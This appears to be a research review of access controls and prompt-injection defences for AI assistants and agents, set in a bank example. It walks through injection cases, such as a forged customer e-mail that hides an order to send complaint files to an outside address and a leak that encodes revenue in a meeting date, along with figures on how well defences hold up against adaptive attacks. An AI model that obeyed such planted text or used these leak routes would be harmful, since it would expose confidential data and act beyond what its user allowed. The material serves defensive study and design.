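Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a company's own examples, helped only with familiar data. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on the collection it had trained on and 0.66 on the other. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports up to 90% accuracy for fine-tuned models. These models rejected outsiders almost every time but caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches between a person's role and their request.

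The strongest result comes from a more recent study, in which Jing and colleagues gave three models 1,215 access requests from the public examples of two policy engines. Policy engines are ordinary programs that apply formal access rules. Each request came with the rules and the relevant facts.

| Model as judge | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests not approved (of 767) |
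|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 84.2% | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 69.4% | 261 | 111 |

One wrong approval in 448 is impressive, although the models may have seen some of these public examples in training. The correct answers came from conventional policy engines, which score 100% by definition and need far less computing power than a model. A company that has formal rules therefore has little reason to use a model to apply them.

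A model judge could be more useful when the evidence exists only in prose, such as an e-mail in which an adviser asks a colleague to look after her customers for a week. Jing and colleagues also tested 160 such cases, involving delegations, handovers and withdrawn permissions. The larger Qwen model and gpt-oss-safeguard got all of them right. The smaller Qwen model was unstable, approving 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden actions in three runs on the same cases with some randomness in its output.

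A judge can also look safe only because it isn't working properly. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller model for its findings in a fixed structure, it returned no usable decision in about three quarters of the cases. The system blocked those actions, so it let through almost no forbidden actions, but also only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones. Similarly, *MemArena* (2026) found that assistants that remember facts about their owner often kept a secret only because they had failed to find it. In one system, the relevant conversation was missing from the top ten search results for 77% of the protected facts, so with a better search it would probably have leaked more of them.

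### Filtering after the search

The bank can search all documents and then have the assistant's own code discard the ones the adviser is not allowed to read. In the example, five of the ten hits remain. If all ten hits were forbidden, the adviser would get nothing, even if the document ranked eleventh was permitted and an excellent match.

This is worst for people with narrow access rights. If the adviser may read 2% of the indexed documents, and permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that none of the top ten is permitted is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. On average, the search would have to fetch 500 hits to find ten permitted ones. In practice, advisers mostly search for things that concern their own work, so the loss should be smaller.

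Microsoft considers filtering after retrieval a mistake, because the forbidden text has already reached the application. It can then end up in a log, or in an answer if the filter has a bug. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs in 1,000 searches. Two returned another team's data, but none did when the database itself applied the access rule to every row. The 0.2% rate depends on which bugs the simulation contained, so it is weak evidence of how often real filters fail. When the database enforces the rule, a programmer can't expose data by forgetting the filter in one part of the application.

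The number of discarded hits can also reveal information. The Hacker News (2025) describes a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform on which companies run internal services. Some pages showed users how many rows the security rules had removed from a list. A user could ask for records above a certain value, read the count, and repeat with another value. Finding a hidden balance between 0 and 1,000,000 kronor would take 20 such questions, because each answer halves the range. The security company Varonis reported the flaw in February 2024. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it, and ServiceNow has since added controls.

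An assistant that tells the adviser "six results about fee rises are hidden from you" also leaks restricted information, though less of it. It should reply as if the hidden documents did not exist.

### Filtering inside the search

Here the index stores a list of permitted people and groups with every passage, and the search considers only passages whose list includes the adviser or one of her groups. The assistant never receives the memo on fee rises, so no prompt injection can make the assistant reveal it.

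The filter depends on the lists being complete. Search software usually splits documents into passages, and Microsoft says in its documentation for SharePoint, its document-sharing system, that each passage needs its own copy of the list. Products also treat missing lists differently. According to Elastic's *How DLS works*, the permissions feature in its widely used search engine shows a document without an access field to everyone and a document with an empty field to nobody. A failed import of the lists could therefore expose a confidential file to the whole company without producing an error.

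Filtering also takes computing power. The search compares the embedding of the adviser's question with the embeddings of the passages. *VADER* (2026) describes the simplest way to filter first: remove the forbidden passages and compare the question with every remaining one. This always finds the closest permitted passages, but it is slow if the adviser may read millions of them. Faster systems follow a precomputed map of similar passages and check permissions along the way. If the adviser may read very little, such a search mostly examines forbidden passages.

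The bank could avoid this by building a separate index for each role, but it would then store every shared passage once for each role that can read it. With a million passages, each readable by six roles on average, the indexes would hold six million entries. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes a compromise called HoneyBee, which splits the index into overlapping parts and duplicates passages only where the gain in speed justifies the extra storage.

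*UBASE* (2026), a paper on the search engine of TikTok's owner ByteDance, compared several systems using filters that admitted different shares of the data. All of them handled fewer searches per second with a filter than without one. The permission test takes little time, but an unfiltered search takes only a few milliseconds, so even a small addition reduces that number noticeably. An adviser who waits half a second for the model's first words wouldn't notice the delay, but the bank would have to pay for more servers to handle the same number of searches.

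### Asking the source system

A live check queries the system that holds the documents to see whether the adviser may open them now. AWS's service first filters the search using the copied permissions, then checks each result with SharePoint and drops any that the user can no longer open. Permission changes normally take effect within about two minutes.

Microsoft offers a search that queries SharePoint directly and leaves all permission checks to SharePoint. It recommends this for companies that need the full SharePoint rules, because its search over copied content doesn't support some of them, such as links that work for everyone in the organisation.

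The drawback is that the check depends on another system. If the certificate that AWS uses to query SharePoint expires, every user loses access to every document. The service withholds the documents without showing an error, so the adviser receives few or no results and may conclude that the bank has no fee policy. Microsoft's documentation on query-time permission checks describes a better response, in which a failed check makes the search return an error instead of a partial list.

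### Stale permissions

The project notes in the example stay visible because the index still contains last night's permissions. If the bank copies permissions at 2 a.m. and the adviser leaves the project at 9 a.m., she can read the notes through the assistant for another 17 hours, although she can no longer open them in SharePoint. With one copy a day, a user can keep withdrawn access for up to 24 hours, or 12 on average if withdrawals are spread evenly over the day. People who leave the company lose their login and can't use the assistant, so the delay mainly affects those who change jobs inside it.

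Even with a nightly update, the permissions an assistant relies on can be more than a day out of date. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer, in a preview version from May 2026, detects permission changes on files that have their own permissions. If files inherit their permissions from a folder or site, it misses changes made there until an administrator orders a refresh. Removing the adviser from a whole project site is a change of this kind, so she might keep her access for months. Earlier versions were worse, because they recorded a file's permissions only the first time they read it.

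More frequent copies shorten the delay, and SharePoint can also trigger an update when permissions change. In the project that Microsoft describes, the customer accepted a limited delay. *ARACDE* (2026) describes a stricter approach for databases that store earlier access decisions. When an administrator changes a rule, the system tells every database to discard its stored decisions, and it cancels the change if any database can't. This prevents databases from acting on an outdated rule, but one unreachable database could also stop an administrator from withdrawing someone's access in an emergency.

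### When several people are involved

All of these checks determine what the adviser may read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieved documents, notes that they don't control what happens once an authorised user has the information. The adviser's letter goes to Mrs Lindqvist, who is not allowed to read the bank's internal files, and these checks would not stop the letter from revealing their contents to her.

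Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore propose a stricter rule. They work at Microsoft, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A model can reveal anything it has read. This includes documents used for fine-tuning, which it may paraphrase even if it never repeats them word for word.
2. Several people usually influence or see what an assistant writes. E-mails have senders and recipients, and shared documents have co-authors.
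3. The wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A question about a project's revenue is fine from the user's manager and not from an outsider.
4. Filters and human reviewers catch leaks only some of the time. In the paper's example, an outsider hides an instruction in an e-mail to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on that date. The draft reply suggests 7 May, which tells the outsider that the revenue is $7 million, and the user who approves it sees nothing odd.
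5. A permission check on the source documents works however the attacker phrases the request.

They conclude that material should enter training, retrieval or generation only if every participant may read it. If the adviser shares a chat with a trainee who may read the fee policies and the guide but not complaint files, the assistant can use only the policies and the guide in that chat. The adviser has to ask about Mrs Lindqvist's complaint in a separate chat.

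The reasoning is sound if the aim is a guarantee, since no filter can offer one. Whether a company needs a guarantee depends on how often such attacks succeed and how much useful material the rule removes. Bhatt and colleagues explain the attack step by step but don't measure either. The guarantee also holds only if the recorded permissions are right, and their paper lists wrong permissions as a remaining problem.

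The adviser's request shows how the rule makes the assistant less useful. Mrs Lindqvist is a participant, and if she has no right to the internal fee policy, the assistant may not use it to answer her. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when a person reviews the draft and consents to the use of a particular document. This would help if the adviser saw that the draft relied on the memo on fee rises, because she could ask why. After thirty requests in a day, though, she would probably approve the use without checking. If the assistant sends letters without review, it can't use the policy and so can't do the task.

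For fine-tuned models, the rule is that a person may use a model only if they may read every document it trained on. A model trained on everything would then be available to almost nobody. Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set, and try to make the number of people multiplied by the number of documents as large as possible. Suppose the bank has three candidates:

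| Group | People | Documents they may all read | People × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 300 | 1,500,000 |
| Advisers | 800 | 500 | 400,000 |
| Pricing team | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The method would choose all staff, although the documents they share may be little more than the staff handbook and the canteen rules. An administrator can correct this by naming the group directly or by requiring at least 400 documents, in which case the method chooses the advisers. Finding the exact best combination can take too long in a large company, so the software starts from existing permission lists and tries to extend each one.

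Microsoft sells a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which companies use to fine-tune models on their own data. This shows that the rule is practical for training. The deployment doesn't apply the rule to retrieval, where it would affect far more everyday requests, and the paper reports no figures on how useful the tuned models are.

Enforcing this rule also takes continuous administration, because permissions change. If an adviser loses access to one of the 500 documents, she should lose access to the model too. If the bank restricts one document to the legal department, every adviser outside that department loses access to the model until the bank trains a new one without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing permissions to future work. When participants have no fine-tuned model in common, as in any letter to a customer, the assistant has to use a general one.

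### Files that were always open to everyone

Suppose somebody saved the memo on planned fee rises three years ago to a SharePoint site that all staff can open. Nobody noticed, because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches by meaning can find the memo as soon as an adviser asks about fees. All the permission checks above would let it through, because the adviser has permission to read it.

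This is called oversharing. Microsoft lists the usual causes as sites set to public, sharing links that default to everyone, folders that no longer inherit the restrictions of the site above them, a built-in group called "everyone except external users", and files without sensitivity labels, which are markings such as "Confidential" on a file or e-mail. Oversharing isn't a software error, unlike the 2026 fault in how Microsoft's assistant Copilot handled those labels.

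Published rates of oversharing come mostly from companies that sell tools to fix it. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites research by the security company Concentric AI, which found that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation was overshared. That figure depends on how Concentric AI defines "business-critical" and "overshared".

Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports another figure from a vendor's study, that Copilot accessed nearly three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The study also counted just over 3,000 Copilot interactions per organisation. That would be about 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, so "accessed" probably includes records that Copilot searched but no person saw.

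*ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders by ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. While 29% said their organisation had experienced a data exposure caused by AI, 93% were confident that their rules could support AI responsibly. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an exposure, and some leaks will have gone unnoticed.

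Microsoft tracks oversharing internally by listing all groups, sites and files and counting those that break its business rules. This works better than a survey because it finds files that are open to too many people before anyone has read them. Microsoft also sells tools for the clean-up. It says administrators can ask site owners to review who has access, restrict a site to a fixed list of people, or hide it from Copilot. Hiding a site is the fastest option, but it leaves the old permissions in place for anyone who has the link.

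The bank could estimate its own rate of overshared documents before it switches the assistant on. It would draw 200 confidential documents at random, ask each owner who should be able to read them, and compare the answers with the recorded permissions. If 32 documents were shared too widely, the estimated rate would be 16%, give or take about five percentage points.

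## Do the controls still work when the model is an agent?

Suppose the bank gives the assistant tools for reading e-mail, looking up accounts and sending messages. Mrs Lindqvist has complained by e-mail, and the adviser types "Answer Mrs Lindqvist's e-mail about the transfer fee". The assistant, which is now an agent, works through these steps:

1. It fetches the e-mail.
2. It looks up her account and the pension transfer.
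3. It searches for the fee policy.
4. It writes a reply and sends it.
5. It tells the adviser that it has answered the e-mail.

A filter on prompts checks the adviser's sentence and a filter on answers checks the report in step 5, and both texts are harmless. Suppose a fraudster wrote the e-mail in Mrs Lindqvist's name and hid a line in it telling the assistant to send the adviser's other complaint files to an outside address. Neither filter would check the line when it arrives in step 1 or the files when they leave in step 4.

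FINOS's draft control *User, Application, and Model Firewalling* addresses this gap by requiring every model or tool call to pass through a gateway that inspects the request and the response.

### The adviser's rights on loan

An agent usually works with the rights of the person who started it. The permission checks described in the previous section would not stop this theft, because the adviser is allowed to read all of those complaint files. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats injection against agents as a problem of authorisation. Unlike a chatbot, which would write a bad sentence, an agent that follows a planted instruction can leak a record or transfer money.

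Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that an attacker can use an injection to make an agent do anything it can do for its user, and that the model can do the same things by mistake. In its example of a mistake, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. Because the agent has read both e-mails, it could include the figures in its reply to Marco.

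An attacker can steal the complaint files only if the agent reads text from an outsider, has access to confidential files and can send data out. The bank can prevent the theft by removing any one of these conditions. If the agent only drafts the reply and the adviser sends it, the adviser sees everything that goes out. The bank could also limit the agent to Mrs Lindqvist's file while it answers her e-mail. That is harder if the adviser asks it to work through a whole inbox, because nobody knows in advance which files it will need.

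### Minimise and sanitise

Researchers at ServiceNow and the research institute Mila put filters at the point where the agent and its tools exchange text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, use two language models as filters, the Minimizer and the Sanitizer. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, the following happens:

1. The agent writes a tool call, such as a message with a recipient and a text.
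2. The Minimizer receives the call, the user's task and a description of the tool, and removes confidential details that the task doesn't need.
3. The tool runs with what is left.
4. The Sanitizer receives the tool's reply and the user's task, and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction.
5. The agent receives the cleaned reply and either finishes or calls another tool.

In the bank's case, the Sanitizer should delete the line about the complaint files before the agent receives the e-mail. If it fails, the Minimizer should strip the files from the outgoing message, because a reply about a fee doesn't need them. The Minimizer does not control whether the call takes place, so the agent might still send an almost empty message to the fraudster.

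The Sanitizer's job is difficult because customers' e-mails contain many genuine instructions, such as "please refund the fee" or "write to my new address". It receives the user's task to help it tell these from planted ones. A filter that deletes both kinds would score perfectly on attack tests but leave the adviser with a useless summary. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found that models often follow fewer planted instructions because they ignore more of the text, including parts the task needs.

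Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their filters mainly on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, chat, travel and office tools. It has ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 949 attack cases in which a tool's reply contains a planted instruction. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
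|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Standard injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer alone | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer alone | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both filters | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The standard detector halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed and still let 8% of attacks succeed. The Sanitizer, used on its own, stopped every attack and lowered the task completion rate by about nine points. Some of that drop may be chance, since results varied by more than five points between runs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer on. In two of them, the Sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed. In the other seven, the agent had the information but made a mistake.

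Adding the Minimizer lowered task completion by another 16 points and could not reduce the attack success rate, which was already 0%. It could still be useful with outside tools because it limits the data they receive when there is no attack, which AgentDojo doesn't measure. Each filter adds a model call for every tool call. With the Sanitizer, the agent produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as without a defence.

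### Faults in the tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues do not regard their 0% as proof that the problem is solved. They criticise three of the benchmarks they used:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | The planted text sometimes overwrites information the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill | The agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack |
| AgentDojo | Some tasks count as completed only if the recipient gets exactly one new message | An agent that does the job and sends a second message fails |
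| Agent Security Bench | The test adds the attacker's tools to those the agent has chosen | Attacks look far more successful than they are |
| Agent Security Bench | An agent that calls every available tool gets a perfect score for usefulness | The score doesn't show whether the agent did the task |
| InjecAgent | It doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks | A defence that blocks everything looks perfect |

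The faults in these benchmarks have a large effect on the results. When the researchers corrected AgentDojo, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. When they let the agent choose its own tools in Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9%. They advise against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent in future.

They also complain that the attacks are old and easy to recognise, so they built a harder test, in which attackers escalate and eventually adapt to the defence, and ran it on AgentDojo's chat tasks. The attack success rate was 30.0% against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor, a rival filter that had let through only 0.5% of attacks in published AgentDojo results. More than half of the successes against the Sanitizer came only after the attacker could adapt. The researchers did not run this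 test on any design that restricts data by rule.

The drop from perfect protection to 70% fits a wider pattern. In a study cited by Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. Attackers who knew the defence got past most of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time.

### What newer models change

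GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at ignoring planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with 389 attack cases from AgentDojo. The attacker could revise each attack six times but learned only whether each attempt had worked. The table gives some results for two of the newer models, both small and inexpensive.

| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini: ordinary tasks | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success | Claude Haiku 4.5: ordinary tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success |
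|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 8.7% | 70.2% | 1.8% |
| PIGuard, a trained detector | 47.4% | 5.1% | 47.4% | 0.8% |
| DataFilter, a model that cleans text | 71.9% | 4.6% | 68.4% | 1.5% |
| Progent, rules for tool calls | 73.7% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL, rules for data flow | 52.6% | 1.8% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

Without any defence, 7 of the 389 attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced this to 2, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 30 percentage points. A company that looked only at this test might decide it no longer needs a defence.

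In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected old AgentDojo attacks worked on a recent model, but 17.5% of newly written ones did. PromptArmor and a small trained detector each cut the success rate of the new attacks to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the detector. CaMeL cut the success rate to 2.5%, and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were about 40 attacks, so CaMeL probably let through one and PromptArmor three.

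Attackers also succeed much more often when they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some targets evidently resist repeated attempts, but most failed within a hundred.

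Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. In Ma and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4-mini with no defence, they succeeded in 3.9% of cases when the user specified the whole task, 8.8% when the user named the action but left details such as the amount to a document, and 33.3% when the user left the action itself open, although that last group had only 24 cases. "Answer Mrs Lindqvist's e-mail about the transfer fee" is in the middle group. "Do whatever the customers in my inbox ask for" leaves everything open, and a filter that looks for instructions can help little when the agent is supposed to follow instructions in e-mails.

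### Controlling data by rule

The alternative to judging text is to set fixed rules for which data may flow into which tool, regardless of the text's content. CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES are the two main designs in the research.

In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model writes a short program from the user's request without seeing any e-mails or documents. For the adviser, the program might fetch the e-mail, extract the customer's question, look up the transfer and the policy, draft a reply, and send it to the address in the customer record. Ordinary software runs the program. A second, quarantined model extracts the question from the e-mail, but it has no tools and can't give the planner instructions. A line in the e-mail about complaint files therefore can't add a step to the program.

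The fraudster could still influence what the quarantined model extracts, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. A small program checks these tags before each tool call and allows or denies the call. For example, the bank could deny any message whose recipient address came from an e-mail.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read it. In Microsoft's example, Alex and Priya may read one e-mail, and Alex and Marco may read another. Only Alex may read a text based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

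FIDES also hides untrusted text, such as an e-mail, from its planning model by replacing it with a variable name. The planner can have a quarantined model process the text, or read it directly, after which everything the planner does counts as untrusted. It can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so that a planted instruction has very little influence on the planner.

For tools that send data out, Costa and colleagues apply a rule that would work like this at the bank:

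| What the planning model has read | Recipient of the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted text only, such as the adviser's request | Anyone | The agent sends it |
| The text of the customer's e-mail | Somebody who may read all the data the agent has used | The agent sends it |
| The text of the customer's e-mail | Anybody else | The policy blocks it or asks the adviser |

The rule in the first row stops leaks that untrusted text causes, but it doesn't cover the model's own errors. If the planner has read only trusted text and mistakenly puts the memo on fee rises into the letter, the rule doesn't block it. The bank could check the readers every time, but then the adviser would have to approve every letter that draws on the internal fee policy.

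### What the rules cost

With the rules on, no real injection succeeded against FIDES in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo test, compared with 152 against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes, which the researchers examined and rejected. The price was a large drop in completed tasks:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES with rules | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
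|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Performance on banking tasks fell sharply because many of them tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. In travel, much of the drop came from the model handling variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, completed 68% of the travel tasks under the same rules.

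Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such comparisons are unfair to rules. Most of them work at Microsoft, as Costa and colleagues do. They say a careful company would not let an ordinary agent make payments unsupervised. It would ask a person to approve every action with consequences, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. They therefore think the comparison should count approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approvals, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the researchers' improved version of FIDES, completed 59.1%. Over the whole test, the ordinary agent needed 48 approvals on average and FIDES needed 19.

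Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by asking the user to vouch for a text once. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user approves the whole e-mail instead of each job. This is convenient, but an adviser who vouches for a doctored e-mail also approves the fraudster's instructions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people refuse malicious requests, which is optimistic given what they write about tired approvers.

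Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task completion vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, against 84% for an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list it at 53.6% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, against 83.0%. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and took 2.5 times as long as the filters built by Bhagwatkar's team on banking and chat tasks. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of their five models. The reduction is probably smaller with stronger planning models, but none of these studies tested the best models of late 2026.

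Some rule-based defences use fewer tokens than CaMeL but have other drawbacks. In *CapLite* (2026), a test on small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite let through none and completed as many tasks with less than a fifth of the tokens. Progent completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, compared with about 29% for CapLite, but let through 676 attacks. Progent's rules also suit some tasks poorly. On a second, more open-ended benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. It completed 43.3% with ROPE, which Ma and three of those colleagues designed.

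### Where the guarantee ends

A rule's guarantees depend on how well the data is labelled and what the rule covers. Microsoft has offered FIDES as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents since May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If the bank forgot to label its e-mail tool, every customer's e-mail would count as trusted, just like the adviser's own words. The labels can also be too restrictive, because one untrusted text makes the rest of the run untrusted, so later steps may need approval even if they have nothing to do with that text.

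CaMeL has gaps too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that untrusted data can determine which of the planner's branches the program takes, and that a value can keep a trusted label even though it depends on an untrusted condition. For example, if a bank's program offers a refund when a customer is angry, the content of the customer's e-mail determines whether the bank offers one.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports that a simplified CaMeL-style check hardly changed the attack success rate, and that Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The check covered only commands, and the researchers did not rebuild the full design, so the check's result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself. It suggests, however, that a company that copies one part of such a design may get almost no protection.

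Researchers have also tested rules less severely than filters. Most of the strong results for rules come from fixed lists of attacks, which once made filters look excellent too. Narisetty and colleagues ran their own small test of Progent on a weak seven-billion-parameter model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single attack template, and they say the result is consistent with rules being harder to beat but does not establish it.

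### Filters, rules or both

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend filters as a strong baseline because they work with any agent, need no rules for each task and let most ordinary work proceed. Costa, Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft want rules wherever an agent can do serious damage, because no filter is guaranteed to stop the next attack. Ma and colleagues also found the best protection in designs that restrict where each value in a tool call may come from.

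A program and a separate model can work together to control what an agent discloses. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer messages from outsiders who try to obtain private information with ordinary requests, without planting instructions. When the agent's own model decided what it could disclose, three new attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items despite one of the best existing defences. In FLOWSEAL, the paper's alternative, a program intercepts every attempt to write or share something, and a separate model that never receives the conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records. Leakage was at most 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival.

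Rewriting retrieved text before the agent reads it also helps where rules would stop the agent from doing its work. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that this protected three families of leading models better than a Llama Guard 4 filter did. The samples were small, and no defence tested removed all the risk in financial tasks.

The bank can choose controls according to what each tool can do. For a tool that only drafts letters, a filter like the Sanitizer and the adviser's own reading are probably enough. For payments, a rule should require that the instruction came from a member of staff, even if this means more approvals. Sending e-mail lies in between, and much of the danger would be removed by allowing the agent to answer a customer only at the address in that customer's record. The adviser's request would still work, but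 the agent could not send the files to the fraudster's address.

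## Do these controls reduce leakage in real organisations?

Most results so far come from prepared material, such as prompt collections, invented customers and simulated inboxes. In a company, a firewall stops a leak only if the text passes through it, it is running as the administrator configured it, and it detects the problem.

Suppose 70% of the bank's potential leaks pass through the firewall, the firewall runs as configured 95% of the time, and it catches 80% of the leaks it checks. It prevents 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 53%, of all leaks. Vendors' tests measure only the 80% catch rate. Raising that rate to 90% would bring the total to 60%, whereas raising the share of leaks that pass through the firewall from 70% to 90% would bring it to 68%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company with an excellent filter can still leak a great deal.

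### Staff who go round the gateway

"Shadow AI" usually means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The telecoms company Verizon estimates how common it is from its own data on company devices. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services on those devices through non-company accounts, and 45% of employees regularly used AI, approved or not. If the 67% describes those regular users, about 30% of all employees use AI through an account that the employer doesn't control.

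Surveys rely on what staff report. Lenovo's survey, summarised in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, gives a similar figure, as does the survey of government staff that Butler (2026) describes for Thomson Reuters in *Shadow AI in government*. Two other surveys give much higher figures. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports one, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports the other, by Cybernews.

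| Who measured | Whom they measured | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon (vendor data) | Users of AI on company devices | Use through a non-company account | 67% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Use without oversight by the IT department | Up to a third |
| Thomson Reuters | Government professionals | Use of tools the organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
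| Survey on the Pollfish platform | 1,020 employees | Use of tools they found themselves | 76% |
| Cybernews | More than 1,000 US employees | Use of tools the company has not formally approved | 59% |

Much of the difference comes from the wording. In the Pollfish survey, 52% of respondents said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many who found their own tool may not have broken any rule. Employees may also not know whether the IT department has approved a tool.

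These figures count people, so an adviser who asks a private chatbot for a synonym once a month counts the same as one who pastes in complaint files every day. Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring AI use, found that 64.5% of activity on personal and free AI accounts was work-related, according to Tech Edition's *Companies struggle to track employees’ use of AI tools at work*. So a good deal of company text probably leaves this way, though the figure doesn't show how much of it is confidential. Verizon found that the most common type of data staff submitted to outside models was source code, as in the Samsung case three years earlier.

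Official and academic surveys of the financial sector rely on answers from firms. They measure how much AI a firm has introduced, but not what advisers do on their own phones, which a compliance department can't report. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), for example, found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage.

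Companies also lose track of models they run themselves. The consultancy FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries for SAS and Microsoft, which both sell products for governing AI. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 92% said that at least one language model in their institution had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. The figure doesn't show what share of traffic escapes control, because one such model was enough for a respondent to be included.

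The bank can estimate how much of its employees' chatbot use passes through the firewall by comparing two logs. If its web proxy lists 1,000 employees who connected to public chatbots last month, and the gateway lists 3,000 who used the approved assistant, a substantial group works partly outside the firewall. The proxy won't record chatbot use on personal phones, so an anonymous staff survey would also help.

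### Policies before launch, fewer checks afterwards

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth AI survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

Some of that rise may reflect a change in who answered the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. The detailed findings rest mainly on the 105 firms that completed the full survey and describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

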